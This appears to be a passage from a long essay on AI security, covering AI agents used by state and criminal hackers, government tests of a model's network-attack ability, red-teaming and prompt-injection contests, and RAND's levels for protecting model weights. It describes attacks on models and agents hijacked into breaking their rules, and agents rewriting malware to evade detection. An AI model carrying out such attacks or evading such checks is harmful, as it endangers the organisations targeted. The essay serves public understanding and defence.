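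Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had agreed to exchange such information. This helped those partners, but a chemical manufacturer without such an agreement still couldn't check its own network for them. The missing indicators are a good reason to call the report unhelpful and hard to verify, but a weaker one to think the attack never happened, which most of the named critics didn't claim.

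The Stack notes that the general picture had some support from the security firm Volexity, which had published a report in October, with indicators, on a group it believed was linked to China. Volexity was highly confident that the group used language models, because the group ran so many different campaigns so quickly and made nonsensical decisions that a person would probably have avoided. But Volexity said only that the models assisted the hackers, which is a much smaller claim than Anthropic's.

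### What was 90% of the work?

Other specialists accepted that the attack had happened but doubted the percentage. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, said in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* that people would still have to check the results between stages, and that ordinary scripts could save as much labour. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attack but wrote that nobody outside the company could tell which tasks AI had sped up, how often people had to step in, or how reliable the results were.

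Klein conceded part of this. He told CyberScoop that building the framework had been the hardest part of the whole system and that people had done it. Whether 90% is a fair figure therefore depends on what it covers. Suppose that the hackers spent 300 hours building the framework, and that in the first campaign Claude did 900 hours' worth of work and people did 100. Claude did 90% of the work of the campaign, but only

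$$\frac{900}{300 + 900 + 100} \approx 69\%$$

of the work overall. The hackers can use the framework again, though. After ten such campaigns Claude's share of the total would be 87%. So the critics are right that the figure flatters the AI if it leaves out the preparation, but the preparation matters less with every new target.

Klein estimated that the operation would have taken a team of about ten people without the AI, but Anthropic published no comparison to support this estimate of marginal risk. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, agreed with the critics that the attacks themselves were "trivial", but he was worried that the AI was coordinating them. Most of the academics Live Science interviewed were concerned about lower costs for attackers, even if the AI had done only half the work.

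Murray suggested that Claude's fabrications might explain why the hackers broke into so few of their 30 targets. That is possible, but the low success rate is hard to interpret on its own, because nobody knows how many of the 30 a human team would have broken into. A spy may also be satisfied with getting into three ministries out of 30, especially if each failed attempt took only a few minutes.

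### Interests on both sides

Several critics thought Anthropic was advertising. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the security specialist Daniel Card, who wrote, "This Anthropic thing is a marketing stunt". He also complained that most organizations can't get their staff to choose decent passwords, and that criminals ruin these organizations with simple scripts. Yann LeCun of Meta suspected a political motive. When a US senator reacted to the report with alarm, LeCun told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that would shut out Anthropic's competitors. He accused the company of using "dubious studies" to get open models regulated out of existence.

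Anthropic benefits from such reports, as it does from its warnings about biological weapons, and the November announcement also urged security teams to use AI, which Anthropic sells, for defence. But LeCun also had an interest in the outcome, because he worked for a company that had given away its own models. Semafor's *Cybercrime as marketing material works for Anthropic* cites research suggesting that a company can seem more honest when it volunteers bad news, but that vague or repeated disclosures may make people suspicious. The missing details may therefore have worked against the report if it was meant as marketing.

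Critics also wondered why Chinese spies would use an American product whose owner could watch them. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, would have expected them to build their own tool. She suggested that they wanted Anthropic to catch them, to show Washington what they could do. A simpler explanation is that Claude Code was good at the job and the hackers expected their cover story to last longer than it did. Anthropic later reported that suspected Russian spies had also used Claude, which makes it less necessary to explain the choice as a message from Beijing.

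### Testing Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered so good at finding security flaws that it limited access to selected organizations. This was meant to let them fix the worst problems first. *Against credulous AI hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that readers should treat the documents companies publish with new models, including Mythos Preview, as advertising aimed at customers and investors.

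That objection doesn't apply to the tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to exploit a weakness in a system to find a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level challenges, which no model could solve before April 2025. But each challenge tests a single skill, and a real break-in requires many skills in sequence.

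AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimated that a person would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed to complete "Cooling Tower", a second simulation, of a network that controls industrial equipment.

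Three out of ten sounds unreliable, but it takes a high success rate at each step to finish 32 of them. If every step were equally hard and the model had one try at each, the chance p of passing a single step would be given by

$$p^{32} = 0.3, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx 0.963$$

For the model to finish six times out of ten, p would have to rise only to 0.984. In AISI's tests in May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, chance could explain the increase from three to six. The first completion of Cooling Tower is clearer evidence of progress.

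The main weakness of these tests is that nobody was defending the networks. The networks also lacked some security tools that companies often have, and the model wasn't penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks once it had access to them, but AISI couldn't say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Simon Willison, who had been cautious about defences against prompt injection, thought the results backed up Anthropic's claims (Willison, 2026, *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*).

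In May, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of language models, thought people were panicking over the wrong measure. They were reacting to a graph by METR, an organization that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. According to PulseAugur's *Gary Marcus*, which summarizes his post, he objected that the graph covers a narrow range of software tasks and sets a low bar by counting a task as within a model's reach if the model succeeds half the time. He also suggested that some of the improvement came from adding conventional software tools to the models, rather than from larger models.

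The point about the 50% standard is a serious one for anyone who wants to rely on a model's work, but it is less reassuring to potential victims of an attack, because an attacker can try again. At a success rate of 30%, five independent attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success, assuming the defenders don't notice the failures. If the first failure sets off an alarm and the defenders shut the attacker out, the chance stays at 30%. The point about conventional tools offers potential victims no reassurance, since an attacker with a model and good tools is as dangerous as one with a better model.

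Marcus also doubted that such graphs show much about AI in general, and AISI had trouble estimating its own trend line. In November 2025 it estimated that models' cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. At that rate, abilities would grow 5.9-fold in a year rather than 2.8-fold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026) says it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

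### A maintainer changes his mind

People who maintain free software weren't selling AI models, and many of them had good reason to dislike AI. One was Daniel Stenberg, the founder of curl, a data transfer program that runs in phones, cars, televisions and billions of other devices. Curl paid people for reporting security flaws. On May 6, 2025, in a post reproduced by Willison (2025), Stenberg said he would ban anyone who sent him "AI slop", plausible-looking reports of flaws that didn't exist. He said the project had not yet received a valid security report made with AI's help.

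Stenberg (2025) writes in *Death by a thousand slops* that about 20% of the security reports curl had received that year by July were AI slop, and only about 5% had turned out to be genuine flaws. Three or four members of the security team handled each report, and each of them spent between half an hour and three hours on it. At 20 reports for every genuine flaw, that is 30 to 240 hours of work per flaw, and some of the team had only three hours a week for curl.

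Then the researcher Joshua Rogers sent the project a long list of possible problems that he had found with AI tools. Stenberg called them "truly awesome findings" and wrote that he had already made 22 fixes. Willison searched curl's code repository and found 49 completed changes that mentioned Rogers's list (*Daniel Stenberg's note on AI assisted curl bug reports*). Other people kept sending useless reports, so curl stopped paying rewards on February 1, 2026. In a talk at about that time, Stenberg described both the slop and the flaws that only AI tools had caught (Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*).

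In April, Stenberg declared the slop over in a post titled *High-Quality Chaos*, his name for the new period (Stenberg (2026)). Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers, had noticed the same change. He said that "the world switched" about a month earlier, and that all open source projects were now getting good, real reports made with AI (Willison (2026)).

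Stenberg accepted an offer of access to Anthropic's Mythos model but never received it, and eventually let someone else run the model on curl's 178,000 lines of code. The May 6 report listed five "confirmed" security flaws. After several hours of checking, his team rejected three as false alarms, classed one as an ordinary bug, and accepted one as a low-severity flaw. In *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026), he concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing".

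In the same text he wrote that AI tools were far better at finding security flaws than any earlier code analysers, and that a project that didn't use them was leaving the flaws for attackers to find. Other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, including fixes for probably a dozen or more security flaws. He had changed his mind about AI but remained sceptical of one company's claims for its product.

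Stenberg's result and AISI's are compatible. AISI measured whether Mythos could carry out a long attack on a network with known weaknesses, while Stenberg's report showed how many new flaws it could find in unusually well-tested code. As he points out, earlier tools had already removed the easy flaws, so Mythos had fewer left to find. A single scan by a third party isn't a full test of what the model can do with more time and money. The scan does show that a project can protect itself by looking for flaws before attackers do.

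This protection takes a lot of work. By late May, curl was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and Stenberg's wife had begun to worry about his hours. On June 5 he had 13 confirmed flaws waiting for the next release, a record for the project (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026*). He had 22 for the release planned for October 14, and brought the date forward because one of them was so serious (Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). TechSpot (2026) reports that the number of security flaws fixed per Linux kernel release rose to nearly 2,000, after years at roughly 500.

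These figures count flaws that people found and reported, and don't show how many of them attackers had used. They are still strong evidence that AI tools can find real weaknesses, because the people who confirmed the flaws would have preferred to dismiss the reports. A large number of reports doesn't necessarily mean that many disasters will follow. Until May, Stenberg could say that every flaw found in curl in the previous few years had been of low or medium severity.

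### Victims in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is a much longer account of criminals and spies who used its models, with cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The company says that the method of the November campaign had spread to every kind of attacker it investigated. By then, some of the software for the method was free to download.

One case involved a group whose methods matched those of Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that earlier public reports had linked to Russian espionage. The group in this case targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and was especially interested in military drones. It took over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. In another case, people whom Anthropic suspected of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding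 money not to publish it, broke into a software company and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also collected over 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 organizations in about 34 hours. Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all of that work.

This account addresses some of the complaints from November. It names the malware and has a section for indicators of compromise. Anthropic also cites a report that Microsoft published in July on one of the Russian group's methods, so at least part of the story doesn't depend on Anthropic alone. If the account is accurate, it also meets the demand for evidence of victims. The attackers used Anthropic's ordinary models, not Mythos, and robbed real organizations, whereas AISI used undefended simulations.

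The Russian case also bears on the bet by Konstantin Berlin of Sophos that machine learning would not help attackers rewrite their tools once defenders had learned to recognize them. According to Anthropic, the Russian group's agents checked whether security products detected its malware. When one did, the agents altered and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it. Anthropic says attackers can now do this faster than defenders can respond, "at least in theory," but gives no figures for how long each round took. Still, Berlin had reasoned that rewriting takes attackers a lot of work, and this group had apparently automated much of it.

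Most of the methods were old. The attackers sent phishing emails, used stolen passwords and looked for systems that nobody had updated, much as Card had predicted. AI made these easy methods even easier. This supports the sceptics' advice to attend to ordinary security first, which AISI also gave companies after testing Mythos. But companies still have reason to take AI seriously, because a skilled hacker who would not have spent an afternoon attacking a small company may do so if it takes only a few minutes.

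How much harm the AI added is still uncertain. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and warns that they aren't typical. The company itself judged how much AI had increased the attackers' speed and reach. The two best-documented groups, Midnight Blizzard and ShinyHunters, were not beginners, since governments and companies had already been dealing with them. A better test of Anthropic's claim that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers" would be the lone operators it also mentions, including a political activist who used stolen access to AI models to run a campaign against several victims. If investigators could compare what such people managed before and after they had an agent, they could answer Easterly's question about which tasks AI really speeds up.

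## Contests, incident lists and institutes built to persuade industry

Years before Anthropic reported victims like these, people working on AI security were trying to get companies to prepare. They attacked their own employers' models, drew up lists of attacks, held public contests and advised governments. Much of this work responded to companies that had never heard of the attacks or didn't think anyone would carry one out.

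### Companies that attack their own models

A company that doubts an attack would work on its product can ask its own staff to try it, as Microsoft did. Anderson (2021) described the lessons in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, a talk at a security conference. Hyrum Anderson worked on the security of Microsoft's machine learning at the time and later co-wrote *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*.

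SoS-VO's *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models*, a summary of a news report on the talk, describes a test in which Microsoft's red team built an offline copy of a system that uses a model to assign hardware in response to requests from the cloud. The team found adversarial examples that could cause a denial of service, leaving legitimate customers unable to use the system. Anderson concluded that a model isn't safe merely because outsiders can't reach it. An attacker may find an indirect route, such as a permitted request that ends up as the model's input.

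Other lessons from the talk supported the sceptics. Anderson said that "traditional" measures such as access control were still the most important protection for systems that use machine learning. For the hardware model, he recommended checking that it wasn't allocating far too much, which can be done with a few lines of ordinary code. The test also used a copy built by Microsoft's own staff, so it shows what damage such an attack could do, but not how easily an outsider could carry one out.

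Anderson's advice was meant for mature companies. A red team needs people who understand both machine learning and the company's systems, and only six of the 28 organizations Microsoft interviewed had been ready to assign anyone to the problem. Red teams were therefore most useful to companies that already took the attacks seriously.

### Lists for security staff

In October 2020 Microsoft, the American nonprofit MITRE and 11 other organizations published the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix for security staff who had never read a paper on machine learning and needed the attacks described in a familiar form. It uses the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of hackers' methods, which many security teams already used. Each column is a stage of an attack, such as reconnaissance, and the entries below it are ways to carry out that stage. In 2021 MITRE turned the matrix into a larger catalogue called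 ATLAS, which also describes individual cases.

The attack on Proofpoint's email filter relied on the scores that the filter wrote into email headers. A defender who sees the attack as a series of stages can stop it at several points. The easiest fix is to leave the scores out of the headers, which requires no knowledge of machine learning.

The ATLAS format suits specialists better than other readers. RAND (2024), an American policy research organization, drew on ATLAS for a study of model theft but didn't adopt its structure, partly because the extra terminology might confuse people outside the security industry.

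In August 2023, OWASP, a nonprofit known for its list of the ten most serious weaknesses in web applications, published a similar list for developers of applications built on language models. Prompt injection ranked first and still did in the 2025 edition. Model theft ranked tenth in 2023 and no longer had its own entry in 2025. Contributors chose the entries by voting, so the ranking reflects specialists' concerns rather than how often each attack occurs.

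Counting real attacks would have been difficult. In July 2022 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and a Stanford programme held a workshop for researchers, lawyers, officials and people from industry. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) reported in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* that most information about weaknesses came from academics, security companies and internal red teams. Nobody kept a standard record of which models and datasets were in use, and many security teams lacked the expertise to recognize an attack. Companies that noticed one rarely told anyone. Participants from industry and government said they would benefit from regular exchanges but had no trusted forum for them. The AI Incident Database relied on public reports and mostly recorded failures and misuse, not deliberate manipulation of a model.

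In October 2024, MITRE opened a channel for companies to share anonymized incidents with other members. This may help members defend themselves, but it won't satisfy an outsider who asks for an example of a real victim, because the reports are confidential.

Workshop participants also considered whether AI weaknesses can be handled like ordinary software flaws, where somebody registers the flaw, rates its severity and issues a patch. Musser and colleagues describe several difficulties. Fixing a model may require expensive retraining, which can make it less accurate, and some weaknesses have no complete fix. If a company constantly retrains a model, a weakness may be present one week and gone the next. It can also be unclear what counts as an attack, since people wearing sunglasses may confuse a facial recognition system without meaning to.

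Participants nevertheless thought the existing routine was broad enough and saw no reason to build a separate one. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, supports their view. Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it on the same scale as any other flaw, although the rating didn't make the underlying problem easier to fix.

### What the contests measured

Contests let people see the weaknesses for themselves. The largest live event took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, with support from the White House. In 50-minute sessions at laptops, visitors attacked models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. One task was to make a model reveal a credit card number it had been told to keep secret.

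In HackAPrompt, Schulhoff's online contest a few months earlier, contestants had to make a model produce a particular phrase despite a developer's instructions. Schulhoff counts more than 600,000 attacks and calls the collection the largest of its kind. Gray Swan runs such competitions as a business, and held the later one in which people hijacked agents from all 13 models.

| Contest | People | Attempts | Average per person |
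|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, 2023 | 2,244 | over 17,000 conversations | about 8 |
| HackAPrompt, 2023 | about 2,800 | over 600,000 prompts | about 210 |
| Gray Swan, hijacking agents unnoticed | 464 | over 272,000 attacks | about 590 |

The units differ, since a conversation can contain many messages, but the averages still show that these contests measured different things. Eight conversations with a chatbot reveal the weaknesses that a curious member of the public might find. Someone who makes 590 attempts is closer to a determined criminal, though most criminals would probably try something easier much sooner. None of the contests shows how often people attack real products.

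Schulhoff reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta have all cited his work, which shows that their researchers knew about it but not that any product became safer. There is better evidence that companies came to value the contests themselves. In *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter* (2025), Kolter says that large AI companies put their models on Gray Swan's contest sites so that the public and automated tools can look for weaknesses. He is a founder of Gray Swan and sits on OpenAI's board, so he has an interest in the practice but is also well placed to know about it.

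In 2025 Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute held a contest with 22 models. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules, and more than 60,000 (about 3.3%) succeeded. A developer can train its next model to resist the successful attacks, but a contest is a good test only while people are taking part. Schulhoff warns against using old attacks to measure how secure a model is. People designed them to beat other models, so a new defence may stop nearly all of them and still fail against someone who adapts to it.

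Schulhoff now considers research on new ways to break models "almost entirely useless", because everyone knows that every new model can be broken. He makes an exception for developers who want to know the worst their own models can do. He advises other companies to test the connections between a model and the rest of their software, for example whether an assistant can open files that the user isn't allowed to see. Schulhoff runs contests and sells red-teaming, so this advice goes against his own interests, which makes it more credible.

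OpenAI also invited about 100 people from universities and industry to a security conference in 2025. According to Executive Offense's *RSA Week WrapUp, Sitting Down with Sam Altman, ++* (2025), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, answered questions there for about an hour. Someone asked for a version of OpenAI's models that wouldn't refuse requests from vetted security researchers. Altman agreed in principle but gave no date, and said the company first had to work out how to check who was asking. The attendees had signed confidentiality agreements, so it's hard for anyone else to tell what they achieved.

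### Stealing the model itself

A thief who copies a model's weights has the whole model and can run it without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. RAND cites estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Jeffrey Ladish, who had helped build Anthropic's security team, told Filan that Chinese hackers who stole the plans for the F-35 fighter still couldn't print out an aircraft. Someone who steals weights, by contrast, needs only suitable computers to use them.

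RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of leading AI companies. They listed 38 ways to steal model weights and asked the experts how feasible each was for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. They defined five security levels, one for each class, and usually assigned a defence to the level for the weakest attackers who could carry out the attack it stops.

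| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | – |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | – |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and the company's own staff | 2 |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | 4 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

Only five of the 38 methods are specific to AI. The others include bribery, stolen passwords and a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. This supports the view that ordinary security should deal with model theft, but the ordinary security that companies practised was far from sufficient. RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

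The experts disagreed most about the higher levels. Some thought the weights could never be secure unless a company reduced the number of people with access to a few dozen at most, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. They also argued about limiting how much data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Suppose that the weights take up two terabytes and a physical device lets out only ten gigabytes a day. Copying everything would take

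$$\frac{2{,}000}{10} = 200 \text{ days}$$

which gives the company time to notice. But customers' answers leave by the same route, so the limit has to be high enough for them. Some experts thought a company could set a useful limit without much inconvenience, and others thought it would be ineffective and seriously disrupt legitimate use.

A sceptic could point out that RAND knew of only one or arguably two cases in which a leading model had leaked. One was Meta's LLaMA, which leaked without a break-in after Meta had given it to researchers. Ladish answered that a company can't easily tell whether it has been robbed, because a skilled spy may leave no sign, unlike a website outage, which engineers notice at once. He also mentioned Lapsus$, a criminal group that stole data from Nvidia and source code from Microsoft around 2022. He considered the group much less capable than most state hackers.

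### Who adopted the levels

Ladish estimated in 2024 that the leading laboratories were somewhere between SL2 and SL3. He praised their efforts, especially Anthropic's, whose security team had grown to 30 people from two when he joined. But he thought they had too little reason to go further. If someone stole GPT-4, OpenAI would survive because it would still have its engineers and its next model. Most of the harm might fall on other people, so he didn't expect commercial pressure alone to produce enough security.

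Others also pressed the laboratories. Dan Lahav, a co-author of the RAND study, heads the security company Irregular, whose *Securing AI Model Weights* presents the study to its customers. METR (2025) compared the safety policies that twelve developers had published by March 2025, and model-weight security was among the components it looked for. Google DeepMind's policy refers to RAND's security levels by name. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compares companies' own policies with the EU's code of practice for AI, which commits signatories to adequate cybersecurity for their models.

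Anthropic's policy shows how such a commitment can weaken. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the original 2023 version followed an "if-then" principle, under which a model capable enough to be dangerous required stricter safeguards, for example against theft of its weights. In the 2026 version, the company argued that some commitments make sense only if its competitors match them, because it might otherwise fall behind. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* gives a RAND security level as an example of the measures affected.

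This is the incentive problem Ladish had described, now stated by a company that had done more than most. The Future of Life Institute judged in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that the industry's safety frameworks "have weak teeth", because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules on who decides. RAND's levels gave companies and their critics a common way to describe security, but outsiders still have to take a company's word for the level it has reached.

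### When the model is free to download

Some people see little point in guarding one company's weights when others give theirs away. RAND partly agrees, saying that protecting particular copies of a model is worthless once its developer has released it publicly. The developer therefore has to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release before deciding how to guard it.

Kolter praises RAND's study but calls protection against theft "only a small piece of the puzzle". A competitor can send a closed model many questions and train its own model on the answers. This method, called distillation, reproduces much of the original's ability for less than the original cost, and a company can't prevent it completely without turning customers away. The competitor may then release its copy for anyone to download, or other developers may reach the same level on their own and release their models.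 A comparable model could therefore become public a year after a laboratory achieves SL5.

RAND includes distillation among its 38 methods and recommends limiting how many queries one account can make, but an attacker can open more accounts. Protection can still be useful despite Kolter's argument. If thieves take a model two months after its release, and an equally capable open model appears 12 months after that release, the theft gives them a ten-month lead. That lead hardly matters for a model that writes advertisements, but if the model finds security flaws, defenders might need those ten months to repair the worst of them. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to give defenders time for such repairs.

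Ladish worried more about source code than about weights. Code is easier to steal because it takes up far less space and many engineers need to see it. A thief could also use it to train a more powerful model. In a later study of such know-how, RAND listed 44 ways to steal it and defined five matching levels of protection. RAND thought most leading developers might already be taking the measures required at the lower levels.

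### Governments, and a change of name

By 2023 some advocates had concluded that better technology wouldn't be enough. Musser and colleagues found that many barriers to secure AI were "social and cultural in nature, not technical". Universities, companies and government laboratories rewarded small improvements in performance more than security. By some counts, adversarial machine learning made up less than 1% of academic AI research, and much of it dealt with attacks that might never occur in practice.

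They give an example of a known weakness with a known remedy. Most machine learning libraries prepare images with functions that an attacker can exploit. Safer functions exist, but the libraries don't use them by default. A team that discovers this after training a model can't easily switch, because the model has learned from images prepared with the old functions.

The workshop's participants saw no need for new laws against hacking AI. They wanted governments to fund research and, beyond writing standards, to provide places to test models or make audits possible. The UK founded its AI Safety Institute later that year. In 2026, the institute's tests of Mythos Preview provided the kind of independent evidence the participants had asked for.

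In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on security risks such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. A few days earlier, the US vice-president, JD Vance, had told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, welcomed the new name and said that security had been its focus from the start. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, objected that the renamed institute would not work on bias.

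The exclusion also went against advice from the CSET workshop. Several participants thought AI weaknesses were in some respects more like algorithmic bias than ordinary software flaws, since AI weaknesses and bias can both come from poor data and design choices. They wanted security researchers to learn from people who had studied how biased systems harm the public.

The new name gave "AI security" official recognition, but mostly in the wider sense of protecting people from misused AI. A bank that wants to know whether fraudsters can fool its payment model learns little from a test of whether a chatbot can help build a weapon.

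### Forecasts and sales pitches

Some advocates' warnings were exaggerated. The best known is Gartner's forecast for 2022, which people usually take to mean 30% of all cyberattacks. Nothing on record comes close to that. But when Microsoft cited the forecast in 2020 to explain the need for the Threat Matrix, it wrote 30% of "all AI cyberattacks", a much smaller group.

The forecast is less absurd if the phrase means attacks on AI systems. In the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, respondents described 15 incidents in enough detail to classify them. Five, or 33%, were evasion or poisoning, but three of those are doubtful, and excluding them leaves two of the 15, or 13%. These numbers are far too small to test the forecast, but they suggest that its plausibility depends heavily on the word that people left out. The forecast itself is also flawed, because nobody was counting "AI cyberattacks"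 and so Gartner could hardly have been proved right.

Later accounts similarly overstated a finding from Microsoft's interviews, in which 22 of 25 organizations said they lacked the right tools. In Anderson's talk this became "almost 90% of corporations and government entities", and in SoS-VO's summary nearly 90% of organizations "do not know how to protect" their systems. Even if the 25 had been a random sample, the true share could have been anywhere from about 70% to 96%.

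Companies that sell defences have the most obvious reason to exaggerate. In an essay criticising his own industry, Schulhoff describes a typical sale, in an account he admits is partly speculation. The head of security at a large company keeps hearing about prompt injection and calls a vendor, whose automated tool finds many prompts that make the company's chatbot misbehave. The vendor then offers a guardrail, usually a second language model that screens the chatbot's inputs and outputs, and says it stops nearly all attacks. According to Schulhoff, the customer learns nothing from the test, because such tools succeed against every model, and the guardrail fails against any attacker who adapts to it.

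One of Schulhoff's arguments is weak. He says that a model like GPT-5 has too many possible prompts to test, a number with a million zeroes, so a claim to stop 99% of attacks means little. But attackers don't choose prompts at random, and the number of possible prompts doesn't show how hard it is to find one that works. A reader replied that a con artist also has endless things to say, yet people grow suspicious after a few failed attempts. Schulhoff's experiments with adaptive attackers are much better evidence. He also says that guardrails didn't discourage the people in his contests, but contestants enjoy the challenge, and a criminal may prefer an easier target.

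He also corrected his account of CaMeL, a defence from Google researchers that sets limits on an assistant's actions before it reads text from strangers. His essay, which was about exaggerated claims for defences, had said that an injection would still work if the user's task required both reading and sending email. In February 2026 he added a note saying that he had misdescribed the original design and that this attack doesn't work against it.

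Musser and colleagues suggest that the US Federal Trade Commission, which can act against deceptive business practices, might be able to act against a company that advertises a model as robust when it has foreseeable weaknesses. As of 2023, they knew of no such case.

No survey in this dispute measured whether false alarms had made people doubt advocates' later warnings. The reaction to Anthropic's 2025 report on Chinese hackers suggests that suspicion of vendors leads some people to discount their warnings, since Daniel Card dismissed the report as marketing, although most of the named critics didn't deny the attack. But the critics also complained that Anthropic had published no technical evidence they could check, an objection unrelated to past exaggeration.

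Alarming forecasts aren't always wrong, either. When an early version of RAND's study appeared in 2023, its lead author, Sella Nevo, told a reporter it was "eminently plausible" that models would matter greatly to national security within two years (VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*). By September 2025, if Anthropic's account is right, Chinese state hackers were using Claude to spy on government agencies. Nevo was warning about what models would soon be able to do, and a sceptic who dismissed that warning because of Gartner's forecast would have been mistaken.

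## Efforts to persuade academic AI researchers

Advocates also tried to win over the scientists who design AI models. They understood the technology as well as anyone, and some of the most famous were among the firmest doubters. They mostly doubted that AI would one day escape human control or cause a catastrophe. A professor could find talk of extinction absurd and still accept that every chatbot can be jailbroken. The security staff in the company surveys, by contrast, doubted that anyone would attack the models they already had.

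### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng gave the best-known version of this doubt in 2015, when he was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he compared trying to stop AI from turning evil to fighting "overpopulation on the planet Mars", and said he worked on neither. He thought human-level AI would need very different algorithms. Translation programs, for example, had been trained on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime, but still translated worse than people. He thought an evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and didn't know how to work productively on something so distant. He was more worried about AI's effect on jobs. At a later symposium, according to the Future of Life Institute, he made the same comparison using Alpha Centauri instead of Mars.

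Ng's strongest point is that safety work on a machine nobody can yet describe may be wasted. Whether the danger is too distant to work on now depends on how long the work takes. If a danger is 40 years away and preventing it takes 30, people have to start within ten years.

In June 2023, Yann LeCun of Meta called the idea of a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous", as Taylor (2023) reports in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. He had no doubt that machines would eventually outsmart people, but he expected this to take many years. He thought that people who feared a takeover were projecting human nature onto machines. He argued that people could still turn off the data centre an AI ran in, and that developers wouldn't build a system they found unsafe. He compared asking how to make human-level AI safe to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before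 anyone had built one. In 2024 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that the threat was "complete B.S.", according to TechSpot.

The off switch is a good answer for a model that stays in its owner's data centre, but a weaker one for models like Meta's own Llama 2, which anyone could download and run on a computer that Meta could not turn off. The turbojet comparison works for failures that engineers can reproduce and repair in a test, as they can when an engine breaks on the ground. It does not cover failures that appear only after release, or that the developer notices but ignores because a competitor is close behind.

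### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both announced in 2023 that they had changed their minds about the danger of AI.

Hinton had long thought that computer models were less powerful than the brain (MIT Sloan). In May 2023, having just left Google, he said that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people, and that he now thought they were very close to doing so (Fortune, 2023). One of his reasons was that many copies of a model can each learn something different and share it at once. He compared this to 10,000 people who all know a thing as soon as one of them learns it (Fortune, 2023). LeCun could accept this description of how models learn and still deny that they would want to harm anyone. Hinton was also afraid of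 what people would do with AI, and found it hard to see how to stop "bad actors".

According to Time, Bengio had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT and needed all winter and much of the spring of 2023 to adjust to how quickly AI might surpass people. That August, he wrote that for most of his career he hadn't considered harmful uses because his results seemed so far from human abilities and the work was "only academic". He now called this short-sighted. Several news outlets reported that he felt "lost" over his life's work. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he denied ever saying so and tried to explain how rational colleagues with similar values could disagree so strongly. In his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he wrote that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry".

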